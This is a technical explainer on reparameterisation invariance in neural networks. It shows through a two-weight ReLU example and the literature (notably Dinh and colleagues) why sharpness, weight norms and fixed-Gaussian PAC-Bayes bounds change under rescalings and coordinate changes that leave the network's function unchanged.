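# Reparameterisation invariance and measures of neural network complexity

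## What is a reparameterisation of a neural network?

A neural network computes a function that depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A reparameterisation is any change in how parameters describe a function, or a family of functions, that leaves the functions themselves the same. For example, in many networks one can multiply all the weights going into a unit by ten and divide all the weights coming out of it by ten without changing the output for any input. This matters to learning theory because researchers often try to explain why a trained network does well on new data by measuring some property of its weights, and that measurement can differ between sets of weights that give the same function.

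Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the population loss is the average over the distribution they come from. A minimum is a point in parameter space (the space of possible weight settings) from which no small step lowers the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, describes the curvature there. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) explains that the trace of the Hessian measures the average rise under small random perturbations, and its largest eigenvalue measures the worst rise within a small ball around the minimum.

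The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. A complexity measure is a number assigned to a trained network, or to a class of networks, and meant to explain or bound this gap. Flatness is one candidate, and the number of parameters is an older one.

### A network with two weights

Most of the difficulties already appear in a network with one hidden unit and two weights, f(x) = b·ReLU(ax), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose that all inputs are positive, that the average of x² is 1, and that the right answer for input x is x itself. When a is positive the ReLU does nothing to these inputs, so f(x) = abx, and half the expected squared error is

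L(a, b) = ½E[(abx − x)²] = ½(ab − 1)².

The minima form the curve ab = 1, one branch of a hyperbola. The points (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) lie on it and compute the same function, so they have the same error on any data and the same generalisation gap. At (1, 1) every entry of the Hessian is 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) has a picture of these hyperbolas for a small ReLU network, and da Silva and Dangel's team plot the same shape for a network with two weights and no ReLU.

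### Symmetries

A symmetry is a map φ from a network's parameter space to itself that never changes the function the network computes. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) requires that the networks with parameters θ and φ(θ) give the same output for all inputs and all θ.

ReLU rescaling is the standard example. Since max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) for any positive α, the map (a, b) → (αa, b/α) leaves f unchanged. For example, α = 10 takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this map to show that several common notions of flatness can be changed at will without changing the function. Permutation is another symmetry. The hidden units of a layer have no intrinsic order, so swapping two of them together with their incoming and outgoing weights does not change the function.

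Rescalings produce continuous families of equivalent points, like the curve ab = 1, whereas permutations produce separate copies. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) write out both symmetries for networks with one hidden layer. The orbit of a point is the set of all points that the symmetries reach from it, and treating each orbit as a single point gives the quotient space. In the running example, with a and b positive, each orbit is a hyperbola ab = c, and the quotient space is the line of positive values of c.

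Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a much larger symmetry. An attention layer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector with a key vector. For inputs X, query weights W_Q and key weights W_K, the scores are X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ up to a constant, so they depend on these weights only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q by W_Q·M and W_K by W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves this product unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) allows any invertible M. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists only rotations for the query and key weights, because it applies the same matrix to both rather than M to one and (M⁻¹)ᵀ to the other.

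A similar freedom links the value and output weights. By da Silva and colleagues' count, the two freedoms together make 2d² of the 4d² parameters redundant, or half, in a single attention layer whose matrices are all d by d. Real models can have somewhat less redundancy. Rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, restrict the choice of M, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out.

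Two parameter settings can compute the same function even when no symmetry of this sort relates them. Zhao and colleagues describe this using the realisation map, which sends each parameter setting to the function it computes. For some networks with tanh units, under known conditions, two settings that compute the same function must be related by permutations and sign flips. In ReLU networks, rescaling may not relate all such settings. In the running example, any negative a gives f(x) = 0 on positive inputs, whatever b is, so (−1, 5) and (−1, 7) compute the same function there, but no rescaling takes one to the other.

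The survey also covers weaker relations, such as maps that preserve the outputs only on a particular batch of data. Two networks related this way can produce the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on new ones. Their generalisation gaps may differ, so a complexity measure need not give them the same value.

### Coordinate changes

A coordinate change is a smooth map to new parameters with a smooth inverse, also called a diffeomorphism. It relabels each point in parameter space without changing the function the network computes there. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish this from a symmetry, which acts on one parameter space with one loss function. A coordinate change φ connects two spaces, so there are two loss functions, the old L(θ) and the new L̂(ψ) = L(φ⁻¹(ψ)), which agree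 whenever ψ = φ(θ).

Log-scale parameters are a common example; practitioners often store the logarithm of a variance so that the variance cannot go negative. If we restrict a and b in the running example to positive values, we can set u = log a and v = log b. The loss becomes ½(exp(u + v) − 1)² and the curve of minima becomes the straight line u + v = 0. The point (10, 0.1) is now labelled (2.30, −2.30), but it still represents the same network with the same weights. Rescaling by α, which adds log α to u and subtracts it from v, does change the weights.

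Weight normalisation, in the version Kristiadi and colleagues describe, is also a coordinate change. It replaces a weight vector with its length and direction, much as polar coordinates do for points in the plane. The zero vector has no direction, so the map is smooth and invertible only away from zero.

### Changes of parameter map

A change of parameter map is a new way of generating the same functions that is not a smooth invertible relabelling of the old one. The simplest case is to write a weight matrix W as a product W₂W₁ and train the two factors. If the inner dimension is at least the smaller of W's two dimensions, the product can equal any matrix that W could, so the family of functions is unchanged. The number of parameters usually changes. The geometry also changes, because replacing W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ and W₁ with MW₁ gives the same product for every invertible M, a symmetry that the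 old description lacked.

The running example is a case of this. On positive inputs its functions are the lines f(x) = cx, which need only one parameter. The loss is then ½(c − 1)², which has a single minimum at c = 1. Writing c as ab turns that minimum into the curve of minima ab = 1.

A one-to-one map can also fail to be a coordinate change. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider a model that mixes two fixed functions in proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸, with w between 0 and 1. Setting u = w⁸ gives the same mixtures with proportions u and 1 − u, and each u comes from exactly one w. But the inverse, the eighth root of u, has infinite slope at zero, which is enough to change the learning coefficient, the complexity measure of singular learning theory.

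Dinh and colleagues mostly discuss one-to-one changes of parameters, but they note that their formula for the new Hessian only requires a map that covers the whole original parameter space. Their version of weight normalisation is not one-to-one, because it writes a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖ and leaves the length of v free, so v and 2v give the same w. Two papers can therefore use the term "weight normalisation" for different kinds of reparameterisation.

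### Comparing distributions instead of weights

Some quantities are defined without reference to the parameters. If the network's output is the centre of a probability distribution over answers, one such quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a true distribution q to a model p, KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)] dy, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. In the running example, if both the right answers and the model's outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1 added, the divergence averaged over inputs is ½(ab − 1)², which is the loss already in use.

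The Fisher information matrix is I(θ) = E[g·gᵀ], where g is the gradient of log p(y|x, θ) with respect to θ, and the average is over inputs x and outputs y sampled from the model. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately ½δᵀI(θ)δ. In the running example, the matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is zero everywhere because a small step along a hyperbola does not change the predictions.

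Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. The description by c alone is regular, since its Fisher matrix is the number 1, while the description by a and b is singular. Both describe the same set of functions, so the singularity comes from the parameter map.

Bayesian methods also need a prior, a probability distribution over parameters chosen before seeing the data. A density that is uniform in a is not uniform in log a, so using a uniform prior to express ignorance about the weights makes a different assumption in each coordinate system. Keeping the same assumption requires converting the density along with the parameters.

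### What invariance means

Write C(θ) for the value that a complexity measure assigns to parameters θ.

- C is invariant under a set of symmetries if C(T(θ)) = C(θ) for every map T in the set and every θ.
- C is invariant under coordinate changes if computing it afresh from the new loss L̂ at ψ = φ(θ) gives the same value as computing it from L at θ. Anything else that the measure uses, such as a prior, has to move to the new coordinates by its own rule.
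- C is invariant under a change of parameter map if it gives equal values to θ in the old description and η in the new one whenever they compute the same function.

A measure that meets the last condition for every possible parameter map can depend only on the function and the data. This is a strict requirement. The parameter count, for example, meets the other two conditions but not this one. Symmetries leave the count unchanged, and so do coordinate changes, because a smooth invertible map preserves dimension. But replacing a parameter c with the product ab raises the count from one to two.

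A quantity can also be invariant under symmetries but not under coordinate changes. In the running example, a²·∂²L/∂a² equals a²b² = 1 at every minimum, so rescaling does not change it. If we replace a with u = log a and apply the same formula, we get u²·∂²L/∂u². The second derivative is 1 at every minimum, so this quantity equals u², which is 0 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and about 5.3 at (10, 0.1).

If a measure uses only the loss, invariance under coordinate changes implies invariance under smooth symmetries. A symmetry T can be treated as a relabelling of the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged, so the measure must have the same value at θ and T(θ). Lau and colleagues use this argument to derive rescaling invariance from invariance under diffeomorphisms. The argument fails if the measure also uses a metric, which is a rule that assigns lengths to small parameter changes and transforms along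 with the coordinates. Relabelling by T then changes the metric, even though it doesn't change the loss. Sharpness relative to a tracked metric can therefore be independent of coordinates and still differ between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Kristiadi and colleagues, whose results concern tracked metrics, explicitly leave invariance under symmetry to future work.

The literature uses "reparameterisation-invariant" for all of these properties, often without saying which. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) considers rescalings of single neurons or whole layers. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also refer to rescaling between layers. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) considers smooth invertible maps between two parameter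 spaces, and proves that a score based on the exact Fisher matrix is invariant under all of them. The method computes an approximation, which is proved invariant only under maps that multiply each layer by a constant.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) mixes the two meanings. Its "smooth reparametrization" is a symmetry, since it maps within one parameter space and preserves the network function, but the proof starts from the Jacobian, as a proof about coordinate changes would. This does little harm when the metric is the Fisher matrix, which is derived from the model's distributions and so transforms correctly under both symmetries and coordinate changes. With an arbitrary metric, such as the Euclidean one, a proof for coordinate changes would not establish invariance under symmetries.

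## Why should a measure of complexity ignore the choice of parameters?

A network's error on new data depends on its weights only through the function they produce. In *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) accordingly write both the training loss and the expected loss on new data using only the predictor f and the data.

### The argument

The case for invariance runs as follows.

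1. Two parameter settings that compute the same function have the same training error and the same test error, so they have the same generalisation gap.
2. Suppose that a complexity measure C determines the gap: for a given training set, the gap equals h(C) for some fixed function h.
3. Suppose also that h is strictly increasing, so that more complexity always means a larger gap.
4. Then C must have the same value at both settings.

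The argument assumes that h is strictly increasing. Without this assumption, C could differ between the two settings as long as h turned both values into the same gap. Even then, sharpness would not work as C. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can raise the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without limit at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. The eigenvalue changes continuously with the rescaling, so we can give any two such minima equal sharpness without changing the function the network computes at either one. A law of the form gap = h(sharpness) would then have to give every such minimum the same gap.

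So far both settings belong to one description of the network. To extend the argument to changes of coordinates and of parameter map, we also need the premise that the law should hold however we write the family of functions. Dinh and colleagues defend this premise by arguing that the choice of parameters is arbitrary, because training selects a function from a given family and rewriting the family does not change how well any of its members generalises. Someone could reject the premise and state a law for ordinary network weights only. They would still need a measure that gives the same value for all weights that compute the same function, and sharpness does not.

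### What full invariance leaves

A measure C that is invariant under every change of parameter map can depend only on the function and the data. With the data and the loss fixed, let θ and θ′ compute the function f under one parameter map, and let η compute f under another. Invariance gives C(θ) = C(η) and C(θ′) = C(η), so C(θ) = C(θ′). All parameter settings that compute f therefore share one value, K(f). Conversely, any rule K that assigns numbers to functions gives an invariant measure if C(θ) is defined as K(f) for every θ that computes f.

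However, a reparameterisation leaves the whole family of functions unchanged, so the measure may also depend on the family. One such measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. It has the same value for every network in the family, so it cannot explain why one of them generalises better than another.

Invariance under symmetries alone is a weaker condition. In the running example, rescaling does not change the product ab, but the parameters (−1, 5) and (−1, 7) compute the same function on positive inputs and have different products, −5 and −7.

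### Laws, correlations and bounds

The argument above applies to claims that a measure determines the gap. Many claims about complexity are weaker than that.

A correlation describes a population of networks, usually those produced by some training procedure. Dinh and colleagues accept that researchers had observed a correlation among trained networks, in which those that generalised well tended to sit at flatter minima. The existence of (10, 0.1) does not contradict this if training rarely ends there. Kristiadi and colleagues write that without invariance the correlation analyses "become meaningless". This seems too strong for a study that keeps to one architecture, one coordinate system and one training method, since its result remains a fact about that setting. The problem arises when someone applies the result to a different parameterisation. Dinh and colleagues make the more careful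 claim that the correlation is meaningless unless one specifies the parameterisation.

Qi (2026) raises this objection in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, citing non-invariance as a critical limitation of the flat minima hypothesis. As Qi describes it, the hypothesis is that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each training step from a small batch of examples, steers networks towards flat regions, which are associated with better generalisation. This is mostly a claim about training, and non-invariance alone does not refute it.

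A bound only puts a ceiling on the gap, so it can be loose at some parameters and still be true. PAC-Bayes bounds show this well. They concern a network whose weights come at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data, and they compare Q with a prior P. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ the average gap is at most

(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / t

plus a term that does not depend on Q, where t is a positive constant.

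In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) apply this to the network of the running example. They take P to be Gaussian with mean zero, and Q to be Gaussian around the trained weights, with standard deviations equal to the sizes of the weights. If P has variance 1 and the trained weights are (1, 1), the divergence is 1. Rescaling Q by a factor α changes the divergence to α² + 1/α² − 1, which is 99.01 at (10, 0.1). The distribution over functions is the same in both cases, and both bounds hold, so the smaller bound also limits the gap at (10, 0.1). The larger divergence is therefore no reason to expect worse generalisation.

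Rouchouse and colleagues use this freedom to search for the rescaling that minimises the divergence. On classifiers for two standard image datasets, the divergence typically fell by a factor of about four and the bound by a factor of about two. Some bounds on the error rate fell from above 1, where they are uninformative, to below 1. Ideally, one would use the divergence between the distributions over functions that P and Q produce, but Rouchouse and colleagues consider this intractable in practice. This divergence is never larger than the one between the weight distributions, so a bound that ignores the choice of weights would be at least as tight.

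### Where flatness came from

The KL term also appears in the arguments that first connected flatness with generalisation. These arguments are based on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that minimises the total length of the descriptions of the model and its errors.

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a trained network and its errors, from which the receiver reconstructs the outputs. Exact weights would be expensive to send, so the sender learns a distribution Q over weights and transmits them in this way:

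1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick precise weights w from Q.
2. The sender encodes w with a prior P that both sides agreed on beforehand. To within a tolerance τ, this costs −log τ − log P(w).
3. The receiver decodes the weights and the errors, recovers the correct outputs, runs the same learning algorithm and so obtains Q.
4. Knowing Q and w, the receiver can work out the random bits from the first step. They are worth −log τ − log Q(w), which counts as a refund.

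The tolerance cancels, and the expected net code length is KL(Q‖P). *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the first version of this "bits-back" scheme to Wallace in 1990.

Imprecise weights take fewer nats to send (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a Gaussian prior of variance 1 and a Gaussian Q centred at zero, a weight with standard deviation 0.01 takes 4.11 nats, whereas one with standard deviation 0.1 takes 1.81. But noise in the weights usually increases the errors, which the sender also has to transmit. At a flat minimum the weights can be noisy without increasing the errors much, so the total message is short.

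Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, turned this into a search for flat regions. They found the largest box around a candidate set of weights such that the network's outputs stay nearly constant inside it, and took the description length of the weights to be minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. They did not want to depend on a good prior over weights, and noted that applying the bits-back argument to a uniform prior gives the same description length.

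Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the KL divergence being invariant under a change of parameters while flatness is not. In new coordinates, the densities of Q and P are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A box's volume can change because there is no second density to cancel the factor. Suppose that one weight can lie anywhere between 9 and 11, and another between 0.9 and 1.1. The first interval is ten times wider, so its weight takes log 10, or 2.3, fewer nats to specify. If we store the logarithms of the weights instead, both intervals have width 0.2 and both weights take the same number of nats. Measuring volume afresh in each coordinate system implicitly replaces one uniform prior with another.

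The KL term is invariant only when P and Q are transformed together, as in a coordinate change. A rescaling symmetry changes the trained network's weights but not the prior, so the divergence could rise from 1 to 99.01 in the PAC-Bayes example.

Researchers at the time knew that the probability of a weight vector can differ from that of the function it represents. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report a remark by David MacKay that two hypotheses representing the same function may have different posterior values. Wolpert, in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, argued that people would rarely care more about a weight vector than about the function it represents, and that the most probable weights need not give the most probable function. When the map from weights to functions is locally one-to-one, the density of a function is proportional to p(w)/J(w), where J(w)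 measures how much the function changes when the weights change slightly. Dividing by J favours weights that can move a long way without changing the function much, and therefore need few bits to specify. Wolpert also suggested measuring the curvature of a peak with respect to the function, not the weights.

The description-length argument remains in use. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, starts from the sum of the expected loss and the KL term. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the smallest value of this sum over all distributions Q is the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian model gives to the data. A sharp minimum scores badly because nearby weights have a high loss. Takeishi notes the rescaling objection and adds that simplicity does not automatically help,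 so its benefit needs to be tested by experiment.

### The objection from gradient descent

The most serious objection to requiring invariance is that training is not invariant. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Near a minimum, each step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηs, where s is the eigenvalue, so the displacement shrinks only if ηs is between 0 and 2.

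In the running example the Hessian at a minimum has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², so the minimum is stable only if

η(a² + b²) < 2.

At step size 0.1, the left side is 0.2 at (1, 1) and 10.001 at (10, 0.1). Near (1, 1), each step shrinks a small error in the product ab to 0.8 of its size. Near (10, 0.1), each step makes the error about nine times larger and reverses its sign. Training can settle at the first point but not at the second, although the two networks compute the same function.

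If the same network is trained on u = log a and v = log b, every entry of the Hessian is 1 at every minimum. The nonzero eigenvalue is therefore always 2, and a step size of 0.1 is stable everywhere on the curve, including at (a, b) = (10, 0.1). Kristiadi and colleagues show that, in the limit of small steps, gradient descent follows the same path in all coordinates if the metric transforms with them. But ordinary gradient descent on u and v uses the Euclidean metric in the new coordinates, so it is a different algorithm from ordinary gradient descent on a and b.

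Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, worked out how unstable minima affect gradient descent on the loss ½(μ − xy)², where x and y are numbers or vectors. This is the running example without the ReLU and with a general target μ. They proved that for almost every starting point, and for step sizes η up to a limit that depends on the start, gradient descent converges to a minimum with ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ 2/η. For starting points near (10, 0.1) with μ = 1, the limit is about 0.038. At step size 0.03, the minimum at (10, 0.1) is unstable, and training moves to one where the sum of squares is at most 66.7. In one experiment, x and y were vectors with ten entries and lengths 18 and 0.09, and training reduced the distance between them from about 18 to 0.015.

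In the continuous-time limit of very small steps, a² − b² stays constant throughout training, so an unbalanced network remains unbalanced. A finite step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the current error, so the imbalance shrinks while the error oscillates. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) concludes from models of this kind that the step size helps determine which representation training selects. However, *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes a result by Liang and Montúfar that gradient descent fails to converge to any minimum above a critical step size, which depends on the starting point.

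Sharpness in the ordinary weights therefore carries information about which solutions training can reach, and a measure that ignores the choice of parameters loses that information.

### How far the reply goes

The natural reply is that this concerns the training process, not the complexity of the trained network. If we train a network to (1, 1) and then rescale it by hand to (10, 0.1), its sharpness rises fiftyfold but its predictions stay the same. The original sharpness was evidence about how the network was trained, and rescaling destroyed that evidence without affecting generalisation. In the running example, every minimum computes the same function, so the step size affects which weights training finds, but not the test error.

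The reply refutes the claim that sharpness, as a property of the finished network, determines the gap. It does not show that the parameterisation is irrelevant to generalisation, because the parameterisation also affects which functions gradient descent can settle on. Suppose that the right answer is μx. The minima then satisfy ab = μ, and the smallest value of a² + b² is 2μ. At step size 0.1, some of these minima are stable if μ is below 10, and none are if μ is above 10. In logarithmic coordinates the nonzero eigenvalue is 2μ², and the cutoff falls to about 3.2. If we train the slope c = ab directly, the second derivative is 1 for every μ, so there is no cutoff.

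We may therefore need to refer to the parameterisation, the optimiser and the step size to explain why training finds functions that generalise, but we do not need to refer to them to measure how complex the resulting function is.

### Invariance is not enough

Even for a strict law, invariance is necessary but not sufficient. A measure that assigns 7 to every network is invariant under all reparameterisations but explains nothing. The training loss is also invariant, but it cannot rank networks that all fit their training data perfectly. The network's output on one arbitrary input is invariant too, but it generally has no connection with the generalisation gap. Kristiadi and colleagues accordingly offer their transformation rules as a way to avoid inconsistent results, not as a better way to predict generalisation.

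## Which familiar measures does the requirement rule out?

Most of the common measures of flatness fail the requirement, as do most measures based on the size of the weights. Dinh and colleagues proved this for flatness in ReLU networks. One can test other measures the same way, by changing the weights without changing the function and checking whether the measure changes.

### The Hessian under rescaling

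Take a network with one hidden layer. Let θ₁ be all the weights going into the hidden units and θ₂ all the weights coming out of them. Multiplying θ₁ by α and dividing θ₂ by α does not change the function, so for all weights

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α).

Now differentiate both sides twice. On the right, the chain rule gives a factor α for each derivative with respect to θ₁ and a factor 1/α for each derivative with respect to θ₂. Let H₁₁ be the block of second derivatives within θ₁, H₂₂ the block within θ₂, and H₁₂ the mixed block. Moving to the rescaled point changes them as follows:

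H₁₁ → H₁₁/α², H₁₂ → H₁₂, H₂₂ → α²H₂₂.

The trace becomes tr(H₁₁)/α² + α²·tr(H₂₂). At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so unless it is zero, at least one of the two blocks has a positive trace. The full trace then grows without limit as α increases if that block is H₂₂, or as α shrinks towards zero if it is H₁₁. The largest eigenvalue grows too, because it is at least the trace divided by the number of weights. In the running example, the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

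Some definitions of flatness allow a few large Hessian eigenvalues if the rest are small. Dinh and colleagues therefore worked out how many eigenvalues rescaling can raise at once in a deeper network. They scale up the layer with the fewest weights and scale down all the others, which increases the curvature in the scaled-down layers. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has k weights, at least r − k eigenvalues can exceed any chosen value. With 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues and a smallest layer of 100 weights, at least 900 can.

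Rescaling also changes first derivatives. Some bounds on the generalisation gap assume that the loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope has an upper limit over the whole parameter space. Rescaling multiplies the gradient with respect to θ₂ by α, so no such limit exists unless the loss is constant. In the running example, (1, 2) and (100, 0.02) both compute f(x) = 2x, but the gradient has length 2.2 at the first point and 100 at the second.

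A similar rescaling happens in ordinary training. Batch normalisation standardises the inputs of each unit over a batch of examples, so multiplying the weights just before it by c leaves the output unchanged but divides the Hessian with respect to those weights by c². Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, therefore sharpens the minimum, yet it usually improves generalisation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*, credit this objection to Li and colleagues.

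However, rescaling cannot make every minimum flat. The trace reaches its lowest value, 2√(tr(H₁₁)·tr(H₂₂)), when its two terms are equal. In the running example this value is 2, at (1, 1). *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) notes that scaling whole layers cannot change the ratio between the curvatures of two weights in the same layer. It concludes that sharp minima generalise well only if rescaling can flatten them. The algebra does not establish this conclusion, which depends on the observed correlation between flatness and generalisation.

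### Volume and worst-case sharpness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays about the same. Dinh and colleagues formalise flatness as the volume of the largest connected region that contains the minimum θ and where the loss stays below L(θ) + ε, for a chosen tolerance ε.

In the running example with ε = 0.005, this region is the strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. At each value of a, the strip is 0.2/a wide in the b direction, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2·log A. Each tenfold increase in A adds 0.46, so the total area is infinite.

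The general proof starts from a small box around the minimum where the loss stays within the tolerance. If θ₁ has n₁ weights and θ₂ has n₂, rescaling by α multiplies the volume of the box by α^(n₁ − n₂). When n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the box as large as we like. When they are equal, every rescaled box has the same volume, and infinitely many of them fit along the curve of rescaled minima without overlapping. All these boxes belong to one connected region of low loss, so its volume is infinite. This holds at every minimum where neither layer is zero. The measure is therefore invariant under rescaling, but only because it is infinite at all these minima, so it cannot rank them.

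Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the largest box that fits inside the region, which keeps the volume finite but makes it depend on the scale of the weights again. For a unit with three incoming weights and one outgoing weight, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 makes the volume of the box 100 times larger. The description length of the weights then falls by 4.6 nats, although the function is the same.

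A third definition, from Keskar and colleagues, uses the largest increase in the loss near the minimum. Dinh and colleagues analyse a version that takes this increase within a ball of radius ε and divides it by 1 + L(θ). One can raise this measure by choosing α so that the rescaled θ₁ has length ε. The ball then contains a point where θ₁ is zero and the network outputs zero for every input, so the largest loss in the ball is at least the loss of that network.

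Within a radius of 0.1 around (1, 1), the worst loss is 0.011. The ball of the same radius around (10, 0.1) reaches b = 0.2, where the network's output is twice the right answer and the loss is 0.5. Around (100, 0.01), the worst loss is about 50.

Keskar and colleagues originally let each weight w move by up to ε(|w| + 1). This bound has the same problem, because the added 1 lets even a tiny weight move by ε. Without the 1, each weight could move only in proportion to its size, which is the idea behind some of the repaired measures in the next section. Keskar and colleagues also defined a version that searches only a random subspace of directions, and Dinh and colleagues could not show that rescaling weights affects it in the same way.

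### Other changes of parameters

Coordinate changes can alter flatness even more freely. Let ψ be the new parameters and J the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to ψ. Differentiating L̂(ψ) = L(θ(ψ)) twice gives JᵀHJ plus a term proportional to the gradient of L. The gradient is zero at a minimum, which leaves

Ĥ = JᵀHJ.

Dinh and colleagues use this formula to change the flatness of one minimum and leave the others alone. For example, a map can shrink a ball of radius 1 around the chosen minimum to radius 0.1, stretch the shell between radius 1 and radius 2 to fill the gap, and move nothing farther out. Near the minimum J is 10 times the identity, so the Hessian there becomes 100 times larger. Expanding a small ball instead would make the minimum flatter. Given any finite set of separate minima, we can therefore put them in almost any order of sharpness. (The map has kinks at the edges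 of the shell, so it is not strictly a coordinate change, but smoothing them does not affect the result.)

Weight normalisation in the form w = s·v/‖v‖ has a similar effect. Multiplying v by 10 leaves w unchanged and makes the Hessian with respect to v 100 times smaller. Unless that part of the Hessian is zero, rescaling v can make the same function as sharp or as flat in v as we like. With this parameterisation, Dinh and colleagues could also make the random-subspace version of worst-case sharpness arbitrarily low.

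The gradient of the output with respect to the input measures how strongly the output responds to the input, but it depends on how we describe the inputs. Dividing all pixel values by 255 before they enter the network, and adjusting the network to match, multiplies this gradient by 255 without changing the prediction for any image. The requirement in its present form does not cover changes in how we describe the inputs, but they cause the same kind of ambiguity.

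### Norms of the weights

The sum of squared weights fails immediately. In the running example it is a² + b², the same expression as the Hessian trace.

Products of layer norms do better, because they stay the same when we multiply one layer by α and divide the next by α. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) discusses a measure proportional to the product of the squared Frobenius norms of all the layers, where the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. But we can also rescale a single unit without changing the function the network computes, and this can change the product. Take two hidden units with W₁ equal to the 2×2 identity matrix and W₂ = (1, 1), so that the network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Both layers have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. If we multiply the first unit's incoming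 weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the norms become √101 and √1.01, and their product rises to 10.1.

The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, has the same weakness. In this example the product of spectral norms rises from 1.41 to 10.05. The path norm, which adds up products of weights along each route from input to output, avoids the problem (see the next section).

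Raw norms also depend on the scale of a network's outputs. Doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU classifier without biases multiplies its outputs by four but leaves its classifications unchanged. This is not a reparameterisation, because the function changes. To account for output scale, Neyshabur and colleagues divide squared norms by the square of the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. Once a network fits all its training data, more training with the usual cross-entropy loss keeps making the weights larger, so a raw norm partly depends on when training stopped.

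A measure can fail the test and still be informative about trained networks. Neyshabur and colleagues trained convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels. The product of Frobenius norms, adjusted for the margin, was higher for random labels, as a measure of complexity should be. Worst-case sharpness gave the wrong order for the smaller networks. Section 2's distinction between a correlation and a law applies here because the experiment compared networks as training left them, without rescaling individual units.

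### PAC-Bayes bounds with fixed Gaussians

As the previous section explained, the divergence KL(Q‖P) is invariant if both distributions move to the new coordinates together. The usual choice of distributions breaks this. Researchers often take P to be a round Gaussian, with the same variance σ² in every direction, centred at zero, and Q to be a Gaussian of the same shape centred at the trained weights w. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the divergence between two Gaussians, which reduces in this case to

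KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²).

The sum of squared weights has returned. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) makes the same observation about bounds with fixed prior variances.

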